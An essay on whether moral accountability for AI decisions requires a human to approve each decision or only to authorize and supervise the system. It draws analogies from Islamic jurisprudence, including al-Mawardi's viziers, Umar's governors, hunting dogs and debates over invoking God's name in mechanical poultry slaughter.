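# Must a human approve every AI decision, or only answer for the system?

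## What it means to answer for a machine's decision

Moral accountability is a person's duty to answer for what they do, which means explaining the outcome, putting right what went wrong and bearing the consequences. Software now makes or prepares many decisions that people used to make, such as who gets a loan or which patients a hospital treats first. Many people, religious and secular, believe in non-transferable accountability, the claim that the duty to answer for such a decision stays with a human even when a machine carries it out.

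The claim leaves open what the human has to do. Some take it to require per-decision oversight, which means that no machine decision may take effect until a human has judged that decision. Others think system-level authorization is enough, which means that identifiable humans knowingly approve a system, its limits and its conditions of use before it acts, and then answer for what it does. If a hospital uses software to order its waiting list, per-decision oversight requires a clinician to consider every patient's place in it. System-level authorization requires somebody who understood the software, approved it, and will have to answer to the family if it puts a dying patient at the back.

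### Why nobody can hold a machine to account

Two Qur'anic ideas express the claim in Islamic ethics. Amanah, or trust, comes from verse 33:72, in which God offers a trust to the heavens and the earth, they decline to bear it, and humankind takes it up. Khilafah, meaning stewardship or vicegerency, comes from verse 2:30, in which God announces that He will place a steward on the earth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Responsibility*, Razzaq and Razzaq (2026) use both ideas to treat developers, institutions and policymakers as trustees of the power AI gives them. They conclude that nobody can delegate moral agency, intention (niyyah) or accountability to a machine. Serevan (2025), writing about the theologian al-Ghazali (1058–1111), ties amanah to leadership in particular, saying that a leader who holds a trust takes responsibility for the consequences of their actions and meets their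 obligations without needing a supervisor.

Islamic law also limits who can owe duties. A mukallaf is a sane adult who is subject to religious duties and answerable for them, which excludes young children and software. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026), a Yaqeen Institute paper, argues that an AI system is a tool because it has no sentience, will or moral agency. It therefore cannot be the direct actor whose act produces a harm, or the indirect cause who sets up the conditions for it, because both categories cover only accountable humans. Liability has to fall on the people who design, deploy or use the system. The paper also relies on a well-known hadith, a report of the Prophet Muhammad's words: "Every one of you is a shepherd and is responsible for his flock." It describes the developers and executives whose tools reach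 billions of people as shepherds in this sense.

All of this would hold even if machines decided well. AbuTaleb and colleagues consider the objection that a religious scholar is "programmed" too, by teachers and culture. They reject it, but add that their case would survive even if they accepted the comparison. The scholar forms an intention, can explain a ruling when challenged, and is personally liable for it before God and the community. Making a model more accurate would not enable it to do any of these things.

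The best-known secular version comes from a 1979 IBM training manual, quoted on IBM's website in *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025). According to the manual, a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". But the premise alone implies only that someone else has to answer for what the computer does. It leaves open whether that person must also make the decision. A company could accept the premise and name a manager to answer for everything the computer decides, yet the manual's rule would still forbid the arrangement.

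### What Muslim bodies and scholars have asked for

Several Muslim bodies have taken positions on AI since 2024, and none has made human approval of each decision a general condition for using it.

The weightiest of these texts is probably the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). (Fiqh is Islamic jurisprudence; the Academy works under the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, or OIC, which has 57 member states.) Meeting in Doha in May 2025, the Academy's council ruled that developing and using AI is permissible by default, on six conditions:

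1. Its purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful.
2. It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
3. It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
6. Those who use it must be honest and transparent and must document it properly.

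No condition requires a human to take part in the decision. But no condition specifies who answers for a harm either, so the lack of a human requirement only weakly supports system-level authorization. The council also recommended a study on whether AI could have legal personality, the status that lets a company own property and be sued. Even if the study found that it could, the finding would affect who pays for a harm but would not change the moral premise.

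Accountability is more prominent in the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), by ICESCO, the Islamic world's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, and SDAIA, the Saudi data and AI authority. The two bodies launched the Charter in September 2024 and later republished it in a journal; 53 ICESCO member states approved it in March 2025. ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), a summary for education ministers, describes separate principles for AI systems, humans and institutions. The governance principles call for human control over AI systems, accountability for their effects, and redress and compensation for harm. The summary doesn't specify whether "human control" means control of the system or of each output.

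ICESCO's Director-General, Salim AlMalik, presented the Charter in Doha and chaired the session's drafting committee, and ICESCO (2025) reported calls to include the Charter in the final recommendations. The jurists only listed it among the documents they had reviewed, and the six conditions include neither accountability nor human control. Accountability remained part of the Charter's own programme, and ICESCO (2025) listed it again among the principles behind a December 2025 agreement with SDAIA to put the Charter into effect.

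The *Jeddah Declaration on the Guiding Principles of Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), from the OIC's human rights commission (OIC-IPHRC), describes human beings as God's vicegerents on earth and warns that automated decisions can blur the accountability of public officials. It asks states to consider independent national bodies with the power to audit AI systems, hold violators to account and provide redress. These bodies would examine a system, or a harm that has already happened, and the scheme does not require anyone to approve a decision in advance.

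Individual scholars go further for particular kinds of decision. AbuTaleb and colleagues, who present their paper as a method rather than a set of rulings, mention human approval only as one of several ways to constrain a system, alongside guardrails, certainty thresholds and verification layers. They are much stricter about fatwas, the rulings that a qualified jurist gives on a question. They would let AI retrieve and pass on settled rulings, which they say even a child can do by reading from a book, but not apply general rules to one person's circumstances. A human must do that reasoning, not just sign off on the machine's. They base this requirement on what they call "accountable authorship".

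Razzaq and Razzaq extend the stricter view beyond religion. They argue that decisions of moral weight, including those in healthcare, criminal justice and employment, require "meaningful human deliberation". They come closest to requiring oversight of each decision on lethal force, where they reject any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human deliberation, because it removes intention from a decision about life and death. They are less definite about civilian decisions. They also recommend review boards, impact assessments and continuous monitoring, which are ways of supervising a system, and they don't say whether a doctor or an employer must deliberate afresh over each case.

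### In, on and out of the loop

People in this debate often use the phrase "human in the loop" for very different roles, such as a person who labels training examples for a learning system or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose sorting these cases by the human's causal role in the decision. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that human's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the human can prevent, modify or override them.

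A quick way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the human falls asleep. The examples below are all functions of one car. Baum and Laux use the car to show that the same person can have several relations to the same machine.

| Arrangement | If the human does nothing | Example in a car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop | The decision never takes effect | A lane change that the driver must confirm |
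| On the loop | The decision takes effect, though the human could have stopped it | A new route around traffic, which the driver can override |
| Out of the loop | The decision takes effect, and nobody could have stopped it in time | Emergency braking |

The third label, "out of the loop", needs some care because Baum and Laux classify human roles differently. They recognise three kinds of human on the loop, all of whom control the process. A synchronous supervisor watches and can intervene before the decision takes effect. An asynchronous supervisor reviews logs later and can change only how the system behaves next time. An anticipatory supervisor sets limits before the system runs, for example by adjusting how sensitive the emergency brake is. If "out of the loop" means that no human can intervene before the individual decision takes effect, then someone who acts only as an asynchronous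 or anticipatory supervisor is out of the loop for that decision, however much they control the system.

Asynchronous oversight already exists as a job. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each week, after the students had received the assistant's answers, each tutor read the logs of at least five conversations and wrote feedback on its behaviour. The lecturer used the feedback to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered.

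System-level authorization is closest to the anticipatory kind. For Baum and Laux, setting limits counts as control of a running system only if the person sets them for a particular use and can inspect what happens and revise them. If nobody can revisit the limits, setting them is a design choice. On this account, an executive who signs once and never looks again has approved a product but does not control the system afterwards.

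A person can be in the loop without overseeing the system. If a decision cannot take effect without a sign-off, the person who signs is in the loop, however mechanically they do it. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for somebody with the preparation and the position to monitor a system consciously and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. A clerk who clicks "approve" on everything is a necessary part of the process but does not oversee it. (They leave aside a more demanding idea, meaningful human control, under which a system must respond to human reasons and its acts must trace back to a human who understands it.) Per-decision oversight therefore requires the human in the loop to judge each decision.

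### Cause, fault, liability and answerability

"Responsible" also has several meanings. Suppose the hospital's software ranks a patient too low and the patient dies waiting. Guy Pearce, a consultant Bonderud interviewed, uses a case like this as his example of high stakes, in contrast to a loan, where the worst outcome is a default. Many people helped cause the death: the engineers, whoever entered the patient's data, and the manager who bought the software. Only those who did less than they should have, for instance by skipping the tests, were at fault. Liability is the legal duty to compensate or be punished, and the hospital might have to pay even if nobody there was at fault. Answerability falls on the identified person who must explain the death, correct what can still be corrected, and bear the consequences.

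Islamic jurists explicitly distinguish sin, for which a person answers to God, from liability for material harm (daman), which a court can enforce. A person may be liable without having sinned, may have sinned without being liable, or may have sinned and be liable, according to AbuTaleb and colleagues. The direct actor owes compensation even for an act that was not forbidden. AbuTaleb and colleagues find the opposite case in American law, where Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. They comment that legal immunity does not amount to ethical innocence.

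Human overseers may also be held responsible for outcomes they could not effectively change, Faas and colleagues warn. And accountability can disappear when too many people share it. Pearce told Bonderud that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability", so both sides of the dispute need to say who, by name or office, will answer.

### Two arguments from one premise

The case for per-decision oversight runs like this:

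1. Nobody can hold a machine to account.
2. Somebody must answer for every decision that seriously affects a person.
3. A person can answer for a decision only if they judged it before it took effect.
4. Therefore a human must judge every such decision before it takes effect.

The case for system-level authorization shares the first two steps:

1. Nobody can hold a machine to account.
2. Somebody must answer for every decision that seriously affects a person.
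3. A person who knowingly approves a system, its limits and its conditions of use answers for the decisions it makes within them.
4. Therefore, where identifiable humans have given that approval, somebody answers for every such decision although no human judged it.

All the disagreement is in the third step, and neither version of it follows from the premise about machines.

The case for having a human judge every decision is that answering for a decision includes explaining it. A director who never saw the dead patient's file can explain why the hospital trusted the software, but may not be able to explain why this patient came last. The scholar in the fatwa case can answer because the reasoning was the scholar's own. But people seem to answer for a great deal that they never judged. Some decisions, such as emergency braking, also happen too fast for any human to judge, so a defender of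 the rule has to exempt them or give up the machines that make them.

The premise is also harder to satisfy than it looks. Someone who approves a decision with a reflexive click has not judged it, and even some real judgments may not be enough. Baum and Laux contrast a judge, who weighs a risk score alongside their own legal reasoning, with a surgeon who sees the boundaries of a tissue only through an AI overlay and could not form the same judgment without it. The surgeon decides, but has no independent view to check the machine against. How far apart the two positions are also depends on what counts as one decision. They are far apart if each patient's place in a hospital's ranking is a separate decision. They nearly agree if the decision is the rule for ranking patients, because the director who studied and approved the rule has then judged it.

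Per-decision oversight can also be defended on grounds that have little to do with accountability. This defense replaces the third step with the claim that whoever makes a serious decision about a person owes that person a human judgment of their case, and it does not need the first two steps. The dead patient's family might accept that the director answers fully for the software and still object that no human ever considered their father's case. Naming more people who answer for the system would not meet that objection. Defenders of system-level authorization have to deny that the hospital owed him such a judgment, or argue that a human review on request would have been enough.

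Their third step is open to a different objection. A critic can say that the director answers for approving the software, which is a different act from ranking the patient. The difference looks greatest when the software does something nobody foresaw. AbuTaleb and colleagues allow no excuse even then. They argue that developers can constrain a system's behaviour, so a company that puts an immature or opaque system into a high-risk setting is negligent. That establishes fault when someone was careless, but it doesn't show that a careful person, who tested the system and set sensible limits, answers for an error that happens anyway.

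The shepherd hadith gives some support to the view that a human need only answer for the system, since a shepherd answers for his animals without choosing their every step. But a shepherd stays in the field and can turn the flock back, which makes him a human on the loop. It would take a further argument to show that someone who approves a system and then leaves it to run has the same responsibility.

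## The ruler who answers for the officials he appoints

No caliph could govern an empire alone, so Muslim jurists had to work out how a ruler can answer for decisions that other people make. The most influential classical account is *al-Ahkam al-sultaniyya*, a treatise on the ordinances of government by al-Mawardi (c. 974–1058), a judge in Baghdad. For al-Mawardi, all lawful authority starts with the caliph, or imam, and everyone else in government holds it by delegation, according to the introduction to the excerpts on the website Sacred Texts. The most powerful delegate is the vizier, the caliph's chief minister. The Islamic website Alukah published al-Mawardi's rules for the office in English in 2014, in three parts beginning with *The Appointment of Wazirs (1/3)*.

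### Two kinds of vizier

A vizier of delegation (tafwid) runs the state's affairs by his own judgment. Al-Mawardi defends the office by citing the Qur'anic passage in which Moses asks God to make his brother Aaron his vizier and partner. He argues that if a prophet may share his task, a caliph certainly may. He adds that a caliph cannot personally handle everything in his charge and is less likely to err with a partner.

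A vizier of execution (tanfidh) only carries out what the caliph has decided. He passes on orders, announces appointments and brings back news. Al-Mawardi adds in *The Appointment of Wazirs (2/3)* (2014) that "mediator" or "ambassador" would be a better name for him if he takes no part in deliberation.

Because of his powers, a delegated vizier must meet every condition for being caliph except descent from Quraysh, the Prophet's tribe. The other conditions are justice, legal learning, sound senses, sound limbs, political judgment and courage. In the Arabic text, which Usul reproduces in *al-Ahkam al-sultaniyyat*, he acts on his own ijtihad, the reasoning by which a qualified jurist reaches a ruling independently, so he must be a jurist of that rank. He also needs experience of war and of kharaj, the land tax. Al-Mawardi reasons that the vizier will do some of this work himself and appoint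 deputies for the rest, and that he won't find capable deputies unless he is capable too.

Al-Mawardi asks that a vizier of execution be trustworthy, truthful, astute, free of greed, free of enmity towards the people, and not ruled by his desires, and that he have a good memory. He needs practical experience only if he joins in deliberation. He cannot judge cases, appoint officials, send out armies or spend from the treasury, so he need not be learned in the law, and he may be a slave or a non-Muslim living under Muslim rule, according to *The Appointment of Wazirs (3/3)* (2014). Al-Mawardi bars women even from this lesser post, citing a hadith and claiming that women have weaker judgment.

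A vizier of execution needs only the caliph's permission, but a vizier of delegation needs an explicit contract that grants both general authority and the right to act as the caliph's representative. If the caliph says only "Look to what is mine", he has appointed nobody, because he could be asking the man to investigate his affairs, carry them out or take them over. Customary practice doesn't make up for a missing contract.

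### What the ruler still has to do

Al-Mawardi does not require a delegated vizier to wait for the caliph's approval before acting, but he gives each man a duty that keeps the vizier from becoming a second caliph. The vizier must keep the caliph informed of his measures and appointments. The caliph must inspect what the vizier has done, endorse what is correct and curtail what is not, because he is still entrusted with governing the community.

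The vizier cannot name the caliph's successor, ask the community to release him from office as a caliph can, or dismiss anyone the caliph appointed. He can validly do anything else the caliph can.

When the caliph disagrees with something his vizier has done, his power to reverse it depends on the kind of act. He may replace a governor whom the vizier appointed, rearrange an army or change the conduct of a war. Al-Mawardi reasons that a ruler who may change his own plans may surely change his vizier's. But if the vizier has properly carried out a judgment, or handed property to its rightful owner, the caliph may not undo it. Al-Mawardi doesn't explain the distinction, but the likeliest reason is that a court judgment settles somebody's rights, while the posting of a governor is policy. His wording protects only proper judgments, which leaves the caliph room to correct an unjust one. Even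 so, a caliph who reads about a flogging afterwards cannot take it back. For acts like that, the main safeguard is the requirement that the caliph look for justice and learning in a vizier before appointing him.

Al-Mawardi also warns the ruler against leaving everything to good appointments. His list of the caliph's ten public duties, translated in IslamQA's *Role of the khaleefah of the Muslims*, includes both appointing honest and sincere people and, as the tenth duty, supervising affairs in person. He says a ruler must not rely on delegation while he devotes himself to pleasure or even worship, since people thought trustworthy and sincere may betray or cheat him. He cites Qur'an 38:26, where God makes David a steward on the earth and tells him to judge truthfully and not follow his desires. He takes the verse to mean that God did not excuse David from supervising the people he delegated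 to. Citing the shepherd hadith, he extends the duty to everyone who has others in their care.

Al-Mawardi justifies the vizierate by saying that no caliph could decide everything himself, so he cannot mean that the caliph should. He requires the ruler to choose officials well, set limits, look for himself at what they do, and correct it where he can. This partly supports the case for system-level authorization, because the ruler answers for his government even though he never judged most of its decisions. But appointing officials does not discharge the duty by itself, so an executive who signs once and never looks again would be breaking the tenth duty.

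### Umar and his governors

Umar ibn al-Khattab, the second caliph (634–644), governed from Medina while his armies conquered Iraq, Syria and Egypt. Reports describe him carrying out the same duties four centuries before al-Mawardi wrote, although some of these reports are better attested than others.

In a report from Sahih Muslim, one of the two collections that Sunni Muslims trust most, the caliph Umar calls God to witness that he sent out his governors to do justice, teach people their religion, distribute the spoils of war, and refer to him whatever they found difficult (Tohed's translation). The last instruction let governors decide ordinary cases and required them to send hard ones to Umar. It also relied on them to recognise which cases were hard.

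The best-known account of an inspection appears in the two most trusted collections, Sahih al-Bukhari and Sahih Muslim, and Al Muslim Plus, a hadith library, marks it as authentic. The people of Kufa in Iraq complained about their governor, Sa'd ibn Abi Waqqas, a revered companion of the Prophet, and even alleged that he didn't pray properly. Umar replaced him with Ammar and sent for Sa'd, who said he led prayers just as the Prophet had. "This was what I thought about you," Umar replied, in the version on Hadith Unlocked. He still sent men back to Kufa with Sa'd to ask about him in every mosque. People praised Sa'd until one man accused him, and Sa'd asked God to curse the man if he was lying.

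Umar seems to have removed Sa'd without believing the charge about his prayers, and he kept investigating after the removal. The dismissal was more a precaution than a punishment. Sa'd answered for what had happened in Kufa by explaining his conduct, and Umar did so by acting on the complaint and looking into it.

A less familiar report, Hadith Unlocked's *suyuti:2 2385b*, concerns an official appointed by somebody else. Umar wants the man's work checked and his conduct described in writing, until it is as though Umar had appointed him himself. Al-Suyuti, the fifteenth-century scholar who compiled the collection, names several earlier collectors and records the report as authenticated. On this view, a ruler must also inspect the officials his appointees choose.

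The most famous of these sayings has somewhat weaker support. Umar said he feared that God might question him if a lamb were lost on the bank of the Euphrates. Tohed's *Hadith 37205* records that Sa'd al-Shithri, the modern editor of Ibn Abi Shayba's collection, grades the report hasan, or good, the level below sound. The historian al-Tabari also transmits it. No one's decision causes the loss, and the river is hundreds of miles from Medina, so Umar is describing a duty that covers neglect as well as orders. But Ibn Abi Shayba placed the saying in his book on asceticism, and a pious man's fear of being questioned is weak evidence for a legal rule. The saying also doesn't address whether the lamb's owner could have claimed its price from the caliph.

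### A caliph who had lost control

The caliphs of al-Mawardi's day could not have supervised anyone as Umar did, because the Buwayhids, a family of Persian military rulers, held power in Baghdad. Al-Mawardi negotiated between them and the palace, according to the encyclopedic chapter *Al-Mawardi*. In *Impaired Foundations, Perduring Law*, Lav defends the view that al-Mawardi's treatise aimed to legitimise this arrangement by fitting it into the legal structure of the historical caliphate. Lav bases his argument partly on the treatise's treatment of delegation.

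One of al-Mawardi's rules fits that reading closely. If one of the caliph's counsellors seizes all real authority without openly defying him, the caliph stays in office as long as the usurper governs justly and by Islamic law. If the usurper does not, the caliph must find somebody strong enough to remove him. Al-Mawardi wanted to keep courts and public duties working, but the paper *Al-Mawardi* condemns the result as a licence for ambitious men to rule by force.

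Under this rule, the caliph is still the source of every official's authority, but he can no longer inspect or dismiss the man who uses it. He is like a reviewer whose approval exists only on paper. Al-Mawardi therefore supports the duty of supervision less firmly than the tenth duty suggests, because he was prepared to call a government lawful when its head could not perform that duty.

### A machine in the vizier's place

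Al-Mawardi and the commentators cited above discuss only human officials. The application to AI that follows is this report's own.

Much of the scheme also applies to software. A hospital director who adopts software to rank patients could choose it carefully, limit what it decides, read its records and change it when it goes wrong. Requiring an explicit contract would exclude software that staff slowly came to rely on without anyone approving it. Following Umar, who took an interest in officials whom others had appointed, the director would also look into components that the supplier bought elsewhere. The competence requirement is the hardest to meet. If only a capable person can find capable deputies, a director who cannot tell a good ranking from a bad one is not qualified to choose the software. The requirement gets harder to meet as software becomes more capable than the people who buy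 it.

The qualifications al-Mawardi requires are a more basic obstacle. He lets only a just and learned person decide by their own judgment, and software cannot be just in his sense because it has no duties to keep. Read strictly, his rules would allow a machine to be at most a vizier of execution, who carries out decisions a human has made. Whether that rules out the hospital's software depends on what the director decided. If she set a rule that the sickest patients come first and the software applies it, she has made the decision and the machine executes it. If the software learned how to rank patients from past records, and she could not have predicted the order, the arrangement looks much more like delegation.

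Someone who favours per-decision oversight might therefore require the human and the machine to act only together. Al-Mawardi's rule for two viziers who share authority in this way is that they may carry out only what they agree on. If one goes along with the other while still thinking him wrong, the act falls outside their authority, because a vizier may not carry out what he does not judge to be correct. By that standard, a doctor who signs off on a ranking she thinks is mistaken has not supplied the second judgment that the arrangement requires.

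A caliph who appoints a person as vizier gains an official who has a conscience of his own and can refuse. Al-Mawardi quotes a hadith instructing Muslims to obey their rulers "in everything that conforms with the truth", which gives an official grounds to reject an unlawful order. Developers can train an AI system to refuse some requests, which may prevent harm. But if it complies when it should have refused, only the people behind it can answer for the failure.

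In al-Mawardi's scheme, the caliph answers for choosing and supervising the vizier, and the vizier answers for his own judgments. These duties are separate, and either man can fail while the other does his duty. So if a machine replaces the vizier, his responsibility doesn't pass to the caliph who appointed it. The caliph still answers only for choosing and supervising, and nobody answers for the judgments.

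A better argument starts from the appointer's choice. A director who replaces an answerable official with software has removed the person who would have had to explain each ranking, and she did it for the hospital's benefit. It seems fair that she should have to explain the rankings and put mistakes right, together with the developers to the extent that they are at fault. That gives her a reason to inspect the software more closely than a caliph would inspect a vizier, because software has no motive to be careful when nobody is watching. A vizier has one, since he knows he will have to answer to the caliph and to God for what he did.

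In other respects software is easier to supervise than a vizier. It cannot be bribed, the director can test it on thousands of old cases before she appoints it, and she can withdraw it on suspicion, as Umar withdrew Sa'd, without being unfair to anyone. These advantages matter most where a mistake can still be corrected. Where a mistake cannot be corrected, al-Mawardi relied on the vizier's own justice and learning. A director who lets software make such decisions needs another safeguard, such as much stricter testing beforehand or a human who judges the case.

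## Slaughter by machine and the trained hunting dog

Unlike al-Mawardi's vizier, a hunting dog cannot answer for its own judgments, but Islamic law still lets people eat what it kills, on certain conditions. In *Sahih Muslim 1929b*, Adi ibn Hatim, a companion of the Prophet whose people hunted with trained dogs, asks what they should do. The Prophet tells him that if he says God's name when he releases the dogs, he may eat what they catch for him, even if they have killed it. Muslims call this invocation tasmiya, and they also say it when they slaughter an animal by hand. The usual words are "Bismillah, Allahu akbar" ("in the name of God, God is greatest").

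The hunter may not eat the meat if the dog has eaten any of it, because the dog may have been hunting for itself. He also may not eat it if other dogs joined in. In another version of the report, *Sahih Muslim 1929h*, Adi describes finding a strange dog beside his own and not knowing which one made the catch. The Prophet tells him not to eat, since he said God's name over his own dog and not over the other one.

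The hunter doesn't have to choose the prey. The medieval jurist Ibn Qudama, quoted by the Pakistani jurist Muhammad Taqi Usmani in *The Islamic Laws of Animal Slaughter*, holds that the meat is lawful if the hunter says God's name with one animal in mind and the dog brings down another. Ali al-Sistani, the leading Shia authority in Iraq, rules the same way in *Islamic Laws* and also allows the meat if the dog takes both the intended animal and another one.

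Ibn Qudama's reason is that a hunter cannot be sure which animal he will get, so his invocation of God's name attaches to the dog or the arrow. A butcher has the animal in front of him, so his invocation attaches to the animal. He may therefore change knives without repeating the invocation, but he must repeat it if he changes sheep. An archer's invocation still counts if he hits a different deer from the one he aimed at, but he must repeat it if he changes arrows.

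It also doesn't matter who owns the dog. Malik ibn Anas, the eighth-century founder of the Maliki school, compares the dog to a borrowed knife in the *Kitab al-Sayd*, the hunting chapter of his *Muwatta*. Muslims may eat game killed by a Magian's (Zoroastrian's) trained dog if a Muslim sent it out, but not game killed by a Muslim's dog if a Magian sent it out.

One human act can therefore cover several killings that the person did not choose and perhaps did not see. By the 1990s, jurists had to decide whether one act could also cover killings by a machine.

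### The poultry line

Usmani watched chickens go through automated slaughterhouses in Canada, South Africa and Réunion. Workers hang the live birds by their legs from hooks on a moving rail. The rail takes them through cold water, which in some plants carries an electric current to stun them, and then past a constantly spinning blade. The blade cuts any throat that touches it, and hot water further along loosens the feathers. Somebody switches the machine on, perhaps at the start of the day, and it runs until work ends or around the clock. In *A Research on Mechanical Slaughter*, Faraz ibn Adam answers a questioner who is concerned about British plants and gives a daily output of up to 100,000 birds.

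The Qur'an (6:121) forbids eating meat over which nobody has pronounced God's name. *The Fiqh of mechanical slaughter* (ul Haq, 2012), a paper for a conference of American imams, reports that most Sunni jurists treat this as a condition of lawful meat, although the Shafi'i school only recommends the invocation. Jurists who treat it as a condition also require the slaughterer to say the words himself. On an automated line, it isn't clear who the slaughterer is. The blade cannot say the words, and the person who switched it on may have left before it kills most of the birds.

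(Stunning is a separate problem, because Muslims may not eat a bird that dies in the water before it reaches the blade. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Animal Slaughters* (1997), also known as Resolution 95, prohibits electric stunning of poultry for this reason. The question is still open. In May 2025, at the same Doha session that permitted AI, the Academy put off a new ruling until it had more research, as the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Stunning Birds and Animals Before Slaughter* (2025) records.)

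### How many birds one invocation covers

In Resolution 95, the Academy prefers slaughter by hand but allows machines for poultry. It also allows one invocation for several animals, but if the work stops, someone has to repeat the invocation before it resumes.

Saudi Arabia's Standing Committee, an official fatwa body, reached much the same position, according to IslamQA's *How is "Bismillah" to be said when slaughtering chickens*. The operator says God's name once, when he starts the machine intending to slaughter. Yet the committee requires a man who slaughters by hand to say it for every bird, because each chicken is a separate entity. Chickens on a machine are just as separate, so the committee's position makes sense only if it is counting human acts, since the butcher makes a new cut for each bird and the operator presses the switch once.

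Muhammad al-Ashqar, a member of Kuwait's fatwa council, was more lenient with the slaughterman. He calculated that a slaughterman who killed a chicken every three seconds would have to say the invocation 1,200 times an hour. That would exhaust him, and the Qur'an (22:78) teaches that God has laid no hardship on people in religion. The Kuwaiti council ruled that one invocation at the start was enough for many birds, and that the slaughterman should repeat it after a pause.

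The Saudi scholar Ibn Uthaymin required the operator to say God's name over particular birds in front of him. In his view, if the operator lines up a thousand chickens, says God's name and starts the machine, all thousand are lawful, but he has to say it again for the next thousand. A visitor told him about a slaughterman at a poultry farm who said the words once when he came in, because he could not say them for five hundred thousand chickens. Ibn Uthaymin ruled that this was not enough. He compared his own rule to the case of a hunter who fires into a flock he can see and brings down twenty birds. IslamQA rejects the batch requirement, arguing that a hunter doesn't need to specify his target at all.

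Usmani takes the strictest of these positions and requires an invocation for every bird. An operator who says God's name in the morning has no particular bird in mind, and hours or even a day or two may pass before the blade reaches some of them. Usmani relies on older rulings about butchers. If a man looks at a flock of sheep, says God's name, and then picks one out and kills it without saying the name again, nobody may eat it. One invocation is enough for two sheep if he lays one on top of the other and kills both with a single stroke. But if he kills a handful of birds together and then kills another, the last bird needs its own invocation. The same applies on a poultry line, where the blade kills birds one after another.

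Usmani nevertheless considers whether switching on the machine could be like releasing a dog. Islamic law relaxed the rule for hunters because of hardship, and the need to supply a growing population with chicken might count as a similar hardship. He is not convinced by the analogy, and offers it for other scholars to examine, not as a ruling. He hesitates mainly because the work can be done another way. He persuaded a large slaughterhouse on Réunion to replace the blade with four Muslim slaughtermen, who took turns cutting throats and said God's name over each bird, and he reports that output did not fall. A bigger plant near Durban adopted the same method. Managers in Canada were willing to do so, but the Muslim organisation that certified their meat rejected the proposal.

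Usmani doesn't give the speed of the line on Réunion, but his report is plausible. At al-Ashqar's pace, four men would kill 4,800 birds an hour, and a plant that killed 100,000 birds in 24 hours would need to kill only about 4,200 an hour. Ul Haq describes machines that kill hundreds of birds a minute, and even 200 a minute would take ten men at that pace. He expects hand slaughter to cost slightly more and thinks Muslims would willingly pay.

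The Islamic Fiqh Academy of India, a separate body from the international one, failed to agree. Ul Haq reports that most scholars at its seminars accepted only the first bird killed after the operator switched the machine on. A few rejected even that one, because a machine had killed it. Others, including the academy's founder, Mujahidul Islam Qasmi, accepted every bird killed until the machine stopped, because they regarded its continuous operation as one action.

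Mohammed Wahaajuddin, a mufti in Michigan, defended the majority's view in a 2023 ruling on Fatwa.ca. He imagines a blade that turns only when a motion sensor detects a chicken. The operator presses a button once to switch on the sensor. Wahaajuddin thinks it obvious that the killings would not all be one act of slaughter, even though one press of the button led to them all. He argues that a blade that spins all day is no different. He would accept a machine that killed a whole group of birds at one stroke and then stopped, so that the operator had to say God's name and press the button again for the next group.

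His example is less decisive than he suggests, because a hunting dog works rather like the sensor. It reacts to each animal as it finds it, and one release can still cover several kills. A Hanafi compendium that ul Haq quotes allows all the game a dog takes while it is still on the errand the hunter released it for. Qasmi's side could say the same of a machine that has not yet stopped. To reject this argument, Wahaajuddin has to treat hunting as an exception for cases where nobody could say God's name over each animal. Usmani's four slaughtermen are evidence that poultry is not such a case.

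None of these jurists was writing about AI, but the two sides in the AI dispute also disagree partly about what counts as one act. Qasmi would treat a whole run of the machine as one act, much as the hospital director might treat her rule for ranking patients as one decision. If she followed Ibn Uthaymin instead, she would look at each waiting list and approve the software for that list before it ranked anyone. Usmani's position is closest to having a doctor deal with every patient.

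Usmani's argument also makes the general permission depend on whether people could do the work case by case. Such a rule for AI would exempt emergency braking, but not a task that people could do just as fast. The example of the four slaughtermen doesn't show that people could do many tasks that fast, because saying God's name takes less than three seconds, while a doctor with three seconds per patient could hardly judge anything.

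Usmani classes slaughter as a ritual act, which people must perform in the form God prescribed, and through which they acknowledge that permission to eat animals is a gift. The invocation doesn't require the slaughterman to judge whether a particular bird ought to die. Even a rule of one invocation per bird therefore requires less of a human than per-decision oversight does.

### The man who recites beside the blade

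Some slaughterhouses try to supply the missing invocations without slowing the line by playing a recording of the words, and others write them on a wall or engrave them on the blade, according to ibn Adam's questioner. Ibn Uthaymin heard from visitors about a quail farm where the birds passed a wall with the words written on it. He called this ignorance and told the visitors to send the fatwa authorities a signed report.

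Resolution 95 also rules out recordings of the invocation. The Lebanese Shia jurist Muhammad Hussein Fadlallah disagreed, according to *Industrial slaughter* in the Encyclopedia of Contemporary Jurisprudence. He thought a slaughterman could use a tape recorder as his tool, just as a man who slanders someone with a recording is still guilty of slander. He still advised caution. Other leading Shia jurists, including al-Sistani, reject recordings. One argument for rejecting them is that the invocation requires attention and intention.

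Some slaughterhouses have people stand near the blade and say God's name while the machine kills. IslamQA's questioner describes a British system in which the operator says it once and five other men in the slaughter room repeat it all day. Usmani saw one such man in Canada and raised three objections. The man had not started the machine or brought the birds to the blade, so he was not the slaughterer. The birds passed too quickly for him to say the words over each one. He also had to leave at times, and Usmani saw him go away for half an hour or more while the machine kept killing.

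IslamQA concludes that the five men are a waste of time and that the slaughterhouse should end the practice.

The reciter is an example of nominal oversight, which is human review that exists on paper while the reviewer lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the outcome. He is an extreme example, because nobody asks him to check anything. He is not in the loop, because the line would go on killing chickens if he fell asleep. He is on the loop only if somebody has given him a way to stop the blade. His presence could still reassure a customer who heard that a Muslim says God's name over every bird.

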